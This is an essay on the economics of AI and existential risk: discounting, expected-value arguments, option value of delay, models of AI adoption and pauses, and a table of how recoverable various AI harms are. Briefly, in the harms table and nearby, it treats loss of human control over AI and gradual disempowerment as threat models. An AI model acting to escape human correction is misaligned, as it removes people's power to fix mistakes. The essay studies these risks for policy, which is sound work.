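Even someone who cares equally about all generations should give later ones less weight if they may never exist. A constant risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year for this reason, which implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction each century.

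The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that this is a problem for people who think the risk is high. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect the equivalent of only four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth only a tenth of a century of human life. Cutting it from 2 to 1.8 percent is worth the same, because the smaller cut protects a longer expected future. Even if the value of each century grew as the square of time, the cut from 20 to 18 percent would be worth less than five times the value of the present century.

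Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives therefore depends on humanity becoming extremely safe. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years requires an existential risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for this century is nearly 100,000 times higher.

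The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils," which will end once people learn to manage powerful technologies. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later century. Cutting this century's risk to 18 percent then adds about 20 centuries to humanity's expected survival, 200 times as much as it would if the risk were 20 percent in every later century.

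Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far, but *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of such a fall keeps the expected value high. With a one-in-ten chance, the cut would still be worth about two centuries.

Uncertainty about the discount rate has a similar effect. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1 percent is at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that giving the two estimates equal weight means averaging the values they imply for the future, rather than the rates themselves. A rate of 0.1 percent makes the future worth 1,000 years and 0.01 percent makes it worth 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.018 percent.

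These replies are partly persuasive, because nobody can be confident that the risk will stay high forever. But the value of reducing the risk now depends heavily on how safe later centuries will be, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### Probabilities nobody can measure

A tiny probability of an enormous outcome can dominate a standard expected-value calculation. If a good future contains 10^16 lives, a one in a trillion chance of securing it is worth 10,000 lives, and anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could justify spending the whole budget on preventing it. Some philosophers therefore give very small or unknown probabilities less weight than the standard calculation does.

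Defenders answer that the danger may not be tiny. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Charles Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Governments also routinely act on small probabilities. They base the value they put on a life on how much people will pay to lower their chance of dying that year by around one in 10,000, or how much more they want in wages to accept a similar increase.

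Measuring a change in extinction risk is a harder problem. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, removing a 10 percent chance of the fading loss in the table is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.014 percentage points. A transport agency can count the deaths on a road before and after it installs a barrier, but nobody could observe a change in extinction risk that small, and expert estimates of the risk differ by hundreds of times that amount.

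A policy can be worth funding for the measurable harms it prevents, even if its effect on extinction risk can't be measured. Shulman and Thornley make this case for pandemics. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the yearly risk of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year to the United States. That is more than the measures they recommend would cost, so the measures would be worth funding even if they did nothing to prevent extinction.

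### The claims of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley support more spending to prevent catastrophes, but they think Bostrom's argument demands too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and parks, and hold back useful medicines to reduce extinction risk slightly. Voters would not accept this, and the people who made these sacrifices would get little in return.

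In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes than the United States does. They judge that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

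| Step | Cautious case |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1% ≈ 0.055% |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $646 billion |

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

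Shulman and Thornley also think such a policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that put future generations first, because both would adopt the best measures, and further measures would partly address the same risk. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

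The main exceptions are measures that help few people now, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. The proposal is to fund these according to how much citizens care about future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such measures.

This is a better basis for public policy than overriding priority because it doesn't require taxpayers to accept a disputed view about people who may never exist. It still depends on the 0.1 points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. In the cautious case, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. The more favorable assumptions leave much more room.

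### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Avoiding extinction may also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, advanced AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should then keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). For the average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

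The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction. In either case, society should not use the AI at all if the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1.

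In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and life expectancy doubles to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
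| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is not worth much more than fast growth. But longer life is the same kind of gain as avoiding extinction, so people may reasonably accept some risk of dying soon if it greatly reduces their risk of dying later.

Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The value of the future is again 1 ÷ *d*, where *d* is the effective discount rate, which includes births and deaths. In the second case, with the lower discount rate, *d* is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future is then worth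 about 182 years without AI and 2,000 years with it, so a 9 percent chance of the longer future is about as good as the certainty of the shorter one.

That result depends on the death rate staying constant forever without AI. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI would halve the death rate within a century anyway, people would lose much less by refusing the gamble. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds growth from other sources and the option of pausing AI to work on safety, and finds that the growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. His model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which Parfit would reject.

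### Does spending lower the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that society will develop AI regardless of the danger and faces a one-time risk of extinction ten years from now. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He gives no weight to future generations. He concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent.

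The best amount to spend falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is half as large, and to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as their own. If the risk is only 0.1 percent, the best amount is zero.

These figures from the March 2025 version are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk by 0.33 points is worth $33,000. The model appears to count all ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of the consumption people give up. If it counted all ten, the best amount in the main case would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4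 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best amount would be about 8 percent of GDP a year. The averages from Jones's simulations use the same equation, so they are probably too high for the risks of 0 to 2 percent that he assumed.

Whether even that much spending is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending $400 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate for their set of measures is more than 20 times as large, though it covers several dangers and counts catastrophes that some people survive. Neither figure comes from an experiment or from past spending. Research on controlling AI systems might even raise the risk if it made companies confident enough to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

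Jones probably underestimates how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. His formula gives them almost the same effect per dollar as the next few hundred billion, although the first researchers can work on the most promising problems. Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing AI catastrophes at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. The case for spending several times that is strong even for someone who cares only about people alive today, but spending several percent of GDP would require a risk well above 1 percent, or much better evidence that the money would reduce it.

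## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible step?

Besides spending money on safety, a government can hold a technology back until people know more about it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what such a delay is worth, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The typical case is a tract of wild land that someone could develop now or later. Leaving it wild this year keeps both choices open, but building on it does not. The result is known as quasi-option value, a form of option value that the OECD defines as the value of what a government learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting gives a chance to learn more.

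### A technology that might do permanent harm

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it yields nothing in the second period and does 150 of permanent damage. Leaving out discounting, deploying it now is worth 10 in the first period, plus a 90 percent chance of another 10, minus a 10 percent chance of losing 150:

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 4

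Now suppose that scientists will find out during the first period whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody uses it. A government that waits gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and deploys only if the technology turns out to be harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than twice as much as deploying now.

If withdrawing the technology would undo the harm, deploying now would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Bad news would eliminate only the second period's yield, and a government that waited would lose 10 without gaining anything. In this example, the danger therefore justifies waiting only if the harm is irreversible.

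The chance to learn matters just as much. Without it, a government that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so it would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, a quasi-option value of 9.

The advantage of waiting over deploying is 9 − 4 = 5, which is not the same as the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to clear up this confusion. The quasi-option value is never negative, but the advantage of waiting can be. If the technology yielded 20 in the first period instead of 10, deploying now would be worth 14 and waiting would still be worth 9. The government should then deploy, even though the step is irreversible and the quasi-option value is unchanged.

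Waiting gives up a certain gain of 10 and avoids an average loss of 15, while the possible gain of 9 in the second period is the same either way. With these figures, waiting for news is better if the chance of harm is above 6.7 percent (10 ÷ 150). If no news is expected, the government should deploy as long as the chance is below 12.5 percent. Between those two figures, waiting is better only if it is expected to bring news about the harm.

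Research is worth less if it misses some harms. If it would expose a harmful technology only two times in three, a government that waited would sometimes deploy a harmful one after the research found no problem. Waiting would then be worth 9 − (1/3) × 15 = 4, the same as deploying now.

### When only use reveals the harm

Sometimes people can learn about a harm only by using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where drilling is the only way to find out how much there is. They thought such cases were unusual in environmental disputes, since biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest.

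If only use reveals the harm, waiting in the example is worth 0. But the government can try the technology at one tenth of full scale. The trial yields 1 in the first period. If the technology is safe, full deployment yields 10 in the second, and if it is harmful, the damage is 15 instead of 150:

1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 8.5

This works because a small trial does little damage. But a virus that spreads or software that copies itself may do the full damage even in a small trial. The same trial would still bring only a tenth of the first period's benefit, so it would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5.

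| How people learn and what harm does | Deploy now | Wait | Trial at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the harm, which is permanent | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Time reveals the harm, and withdrawal undoes it | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Only use reveals the harm, which grows with scale | 4 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Only use reveals the harm, which is the same at any scale | 4 | 0 | −5 |

In the last case, full deployment beats both waiting and a trial, because a trial carries the full risk but brings only part of the benefit. If the chance of harm were above 12.5 percent, the government would do better never to use the technology. A reliable test that did not require releasing the technology would raise the best available result from 4 to 9, so it would be worth up to 5.

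The value of 8.5 also holds only if a small trial always reveals the harm. If a trial at one tenth of full scale had only a one in ten chance of revealing it, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 10 to 9.1 percent. That drop is too small to justify expanding, and the trial would be worth just 0.4. The trial would have to catch the harm at least two times in three to be worth more than full deployment. Some side effects also take years to appear, whatever the size of the trial.

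A trial is useful only if someone can still act on the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, argues that a pilot preserves an option only if the possible loss is limited and the company still has a real decision to make afterward. A hospital that dismisses its typists before testing transcription software has already made most of the decision.

### Economic models of AI adoption

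Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone reveals the danger. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it by then could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times the value of what they produced with it.

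Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. After 20 such years, the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen from 20 to about 8 percent. Society should therefore start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as it becomes more confident. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

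When the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, faster progress leads to slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and a few years of delay matter less because more of the benefits lie in the distant future. If the damage would be small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

These delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first industries should switch after about 18 years in the slower-growth case, but after about three if the new technology were 20 percent more productive from the start.

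The economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI, and argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that this generally favors faster adoption. Suppose AI yields 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does 40 of damage in each period of use. With no way to learn, a government should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful and the government can then withdraw it, the government should accept a chance of up to 40 percent, where the expected payoff over both periods is 10 − 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 0.

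Gans's conclusion is weaker if adoption is irreversible. Learning by doing then leads an optimistic government to adopt less at first, and a mildly pessimistic one to adopt more. With the same numbers, a government that thinks the chance of harm is 20 percent should start at about two-thirds of full adoption, although it would adopt fully if it could not learn. One that thinks the chance is 26 percent should start at just under half, although it would not adopt at all if it could not learn. (These figures follow from Gans's equations, but some solutions printed in the 2024 manuscript differ, apparently because of algebra errors.)

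The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans notes that lab tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the lab as outside it, as drugs and building materials mostly do. Lab tests work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A test of AI in schools might show that students lose motivation but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn something from early use in a few industries, but leave this for later research.

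*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back, while a regulator caps how far it may go in each period and revises the cap as news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best guaranteed result even if the company knows more than the regulator and bears only part of the harm. If the company stays below the limit, it does so to keep its options open, which also protects everyone else. However, the model assumes that a small step can do only a small amount of harm, so it doesn't cover a technology that does its full damage in any trial.

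Waiting can also be dangerous because the AI systems already in use keep running. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk from operating today's system, which builds up every month, from the risk of building a stronger one. A pause in development stops only the second. If today's system carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, the chance of catastrophe during a one-year pause would be about 11 percent.

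In Gan's main scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The one-year pause would reduce the total risk if research during it cut the later danger by more than about 9 percent. A pause in which the company only served customers would make things worse. In one of Gan's plans, the company first does only safety research and then resumes development. Its total computing power keeps growing, so development then takes a smaller share of it. Even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. Gan's risk figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

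### Sunstein's principle and the permanent costs of waiting

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while more information arrives.

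Waiting can cause permanent losses too. A patient who dies while regulators wait for more data cannot benefit from a cure they approve later. When an industry closes, its engineers take their skills to other work. The OECD notes that the cost of a policy can also be irreversible, as when it requires equipment with only one use. Gans cites research showing that patents on medical implants fell 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability, and some of the missing inventions may never appear.

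In the example, if a delay drove away half of the industry, so that the technology yielded only 5 in the second period, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, barely more than the 4 from deploying now. Waiting would also be worth 4.5 if the industry stayed but there were an even chance that the agency enforcing the delay never lifted it, even after the technology proved safe. Waiting is better than deploying now only if that chance is below about 56 percent. A delay that ends on a set date unless the government renews it is therefore worth more than an open-ended one.

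Delaying regulation can also be an irreversible step. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools depend on chatbots, it may be impossible to remove the chatbots even if they turn out to harm learning. Regulators who wait for better data can still choose to regulate later, but by then it may be too late to undo the technology's adoption.

Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that delay is harmful in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Like Jones, he finds that the prospect of much longer lives can justify accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. His advice, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning to build capable AI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

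A late pause lets researchers test the system they are worried about, but it also comes when that system is most dangerous to keep running, which is the problem Gan describes.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7 percent. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than were lost by waiting. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be about 0.07 points. Both are small compared with the risks Bostrom is willing to accept, so the case for waiting depends on whether a year would reduce the danger at all.

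Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he left out minimizing existential risk for its own sake, a goal that could change the best timing. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers it abhorrent to argue for speeding up AI in the present circumstances.

### When the principle still gives an answer

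Sunstein's principle is most useful when the loss from waiting is temporary, the loss from going ahead is permanent, and someone is likely to learn something in the meantime that could change the decision. A good example is a six-month delay for a test that a laboratory can finish in five months. If no research is planned during a delay, the government should judge the delay by the same standards as an announced ban.

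Regulators often don't need an exact probability. In the two-period example, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above 6.7 percent. If experts agreed only that the chance was between 7 and 50 percent, the government should wait, and if they put it between 1 and 6 percent, it should deploy. The experts would need to narrow their range only if it included 6.7 percent. Sunstein's later essay *‘We simply do not know’* recommends this kind of break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing which figure is right.

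Sometimes regulators can't estimate even a range of probabilities, and waiting would teach them too little or take too long. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that governments should then choose the policy with the best worst case, and that this favors regulating AI now. Sunstein accepts this rule only when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up very large gains. He points out that eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and wealth. A society that paid to remove a thousand possible catastrophes might also have no money left to prevent harms that were 90 percent likely.

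These conditions can justify strict limits on one dangerous use of a technology but not on the rest. Suppose a laboratory wants to release an engineered microbe that would slightly improve crop yields but might spread out of control. Farmers would lose little if the government refused, but nobody could recall the microbe once it was released. If the microbe could prevent a famine, the decision would be much harder, because the deaths from refusing would be permanent too.

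## Which AI harms could a society recover from, and how completely?

Limiting one dangerous use of AI while allowing the rest makes sense only if governments can tell which harms a society could repair. Based on the differences between Hiroshima's recovery and that of the Dust Bowl's eroded counties, we can ask what each AI harm would destroy, whether its cause would stop, and whether unaffected people could help.

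The table applies these tests to seven harms. The last column shows how well the evidence supports the expected recovery, not how likely the harm is.

| Harm | Main loss | Would the cause stop? | Who could help | Nearest past shock | Expected recovery | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Occupations and pay | No, the technology stays | Governments and growing industries | Telephone operators, towns exposed to Chinese imports | Output recovers, many displaced workers don't | High while other work exists, otherwise low |
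| AI investment bust | Investment and share prices | Yes | Central banks and governments | Dot-com crash of 2000 | Output regains its old peak within a few years | Fairly high unless banks fail |
| Disabled infrastructure | Days or weeks of service | Usually | Engineers and unaffected firms | CrowdStrike outage of 2024 | Nearly complete within weeks | High for software, lower for wrecked equipment |
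| Pandemic made with AI help | Lives | Not if attackers strike again | Few places, if it spreads worldwide | COVID-19, Black Death | Output recovers in years or decades | High for a death rate like COVID-19's, low for a far deadlier disease |
| Published model weights | Control over who uses the model | No | Defenders | Leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 | Depends on what users attack | High that nobody can recall the weights |
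| Entrenched rule by a small group | The power to change the government | No, the rulers resist | Other countries, if any are free | Dictatorships of the 20th century | Decades in one country, perhaps never worldwide | Low |
| Loss of human control over AI | The power to correct mistakes | No | Nobody | None close | None if the loss lasts | Low on whether it would last |

### Mass job loss

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3 percent, Lichtenberg reports. In June 2026 Briggs put the number of displaced Americans at 15 million over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year, which would add about 60 percent to the roughly 2.5 million Americans who already lose their jobs to closures and cuts each year. By comparison, Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American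 factory jobs in total from 2000 to 2007.

The losses would probably come in bursts. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Briggs also found that, in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, each extra percentage point of national unemployment was associated with an extra 4 percent fall in employment over five years.

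If AI follows this pattern, the country would grow richer and the next generation would mostly find other work, but many displaced workers would never earn as much as they otherwise would have. Mass job loss would then be partly recoverable, as long as there is other work to find. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that there will be, arguing in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may take over complex work too, and that firms and students may stop investing in the skills they expect it to replace.

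The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, found no widespread displacement so far, though the risk looked larger for early-career and low-skilled workers. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said AI will affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide. That figure doesn't show how many jobs could be lost, because it combines the jobs that AI improves with those it eliminates. The surveys are good evidence about today's AI but weak evidence about systems that could do most jobs.

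### A bust after the AI investment boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. Together with Oracle, they have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports plans to raise the industry's yearly spending by another $500 billion. The macroeconomists in that survey named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next American recession, but their most common guess was that the recession would start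 in 2029 or later.

*AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Bloomberg Economics model of an AI bust in which American shares fall 20 percent, borrowing costs rise and data-center construction stops. World output would be 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion. American growth in 2027 would fall from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, with two quarters of contraction. The economies that make the chips would lose the most, about 4 percent of GDP in Taiwan and more than 2 percent in South Korea. Bloomberg treats these as rough estimates and compares the shock to the dot-com crash of 2000 rather than the crisis of 2008, because banks would face more defaults without collapsing.

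After the dot-com crash, American output returned to its peak within about a year. Employment took four years, and the Nasdaq index of technology shares took fifteen. After an AI bust of similar size, the economy as a whole would therefore recover quickly and workers more slowly, while some investors might never recover their losses.

Other forecasters expect less damage. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) describes a forecast in which demand for AI services holds up and growth only slows. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) points out that the United States imports much of its AI equipment, so falling investment would also cut imports and might leave GDP little changed. The fall in share prices would matter more. By one estimate, Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so a loss of $3 trillion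 would cut their spending by $81 billion, or about a quarter of a percent of GDP. That estimate excludes any further cut in spending if a disorderly crash frightened people. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that economists have not settled the matter, and that many think even a gradual contraction in AI investment could cripple growth.

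A bust would be much harder to recover from if it spread to the banks. In *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯 (2026) reported the OECD's warning that companies are financing AI with more debt and more complicated arrangements, and that their chips may become obsolete before they pay for themselves. Chips used as collateral would then lose value just as lenders worried about being repaid. If a banking crisis followed, the loss could be 4 to 10 percent, the range economists find after such crises, and it might not fade.

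Governments would also have less room to respond than they would like. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) quotes the OECD's warning that economic buffers are "wearing thin," because households have drawn on their savings and governments have stretched their budgets. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) describes an OECD scenario in which a stock market crash combined with high energy prices cuts world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028. Those cuts would leave output about 1.3 percent below its expected path.

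### Cyberattacks and faulty updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said 97 percent of its Windows software was running again. If technicians repaired a constant share of the remaining computers each day, the half-life of the damage was a little over a day. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered much sooner.

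The cause of the CrowdStrike outage was clear and was stopped within hours, and CrowdStrike was able to help. An attack is harder to recover from because the attacker can come back. How quickly a society recovers then depends on whether defenders can fix a flaw before attackers learn to use it.

In October 2026, defenders won such a race. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had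 reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Suppose website owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable servers every five days. If attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, only 6 percent of the servers are still vulnerable when it is ready. That share rises to 50 percent if they need five days and 87 percent if they need one. Faster attackers can therefore do far more damage even if defenders work as fast as before. OpenAI and more than 100 other organizations warned in August that AI-powered cyberattacks could surge within months (Cirrone 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*). They are concerned that defenders will not keep up and that critical infrastructure is at greater risk (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within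 Months*).

Rushing repairs can cause further harm. In November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and airlines canceled about 12,000 flights, with disruption lasting into the weekend, according to Edwards (2026) in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*. Microsoft services and several large banks also had outages in the same period. Banking and National Security Agency sources told Congress that organizations had overloaded old systems by installing too many security fixes at once, because AI was finding so many flaws, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. This explanation is plausible but rests largely on unnamed sources. A week into the outages, the government had still not given a satisfying account of the cause, according to Tangermann (2026) in *The Trump Administration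 Is Absolutely Flailing*.

The OECD estimates that one severe AI incident in the United States could cost $11 billion to $85 billion, according to 冯. Even the highest figure is less than 0.3 percent of American GDP, so the country could recover from a single incident of this kind. Recovery would take longer after an attack that destroyed equipment, because replacing a large power transformer can take more than a year. Recovery is least certain if attacks continue while people are still repairing earlier damage.

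### A pandemic made with AI help

COVID-19 shows that a society can recover even when many of its members do not. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, and by 2024 it had risen above its 2019 level, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But more than a million Americans had died, and many others have lasting symptoms.

Recovery from a far deadlier disease can take centuries. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people after 1348, and the population did not regain its old level until the early 17th century. Yet surviving workers' wages rose because landowners had fewer people to choose from, and the government and the church kept working throughout. English society recovered even from this, but a government today could not treat such a harm as tolerable.

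Natural pandemics usually ease as people become immune. Someone who made diseases on purpose could release several, at once or in succession, and could target crops as well as people. A worldwide pandemic would leave few undamaged places that could send help. Past pandemics are therefore a good guide to a disease about as deadly as COVID-19, but a poor guide to one designed to be worse.

It is also unclear how much AI adds to the danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in which a drug-discovery model proposed toxic molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. The research involved chemicals rather than germs, and the researchers did not make the molecules. It shows that AI can help design toxic molecules, but an attacker would also need to produce and spread them.

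### Model weights nobody can recall

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run and alter the model without its developer. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back.

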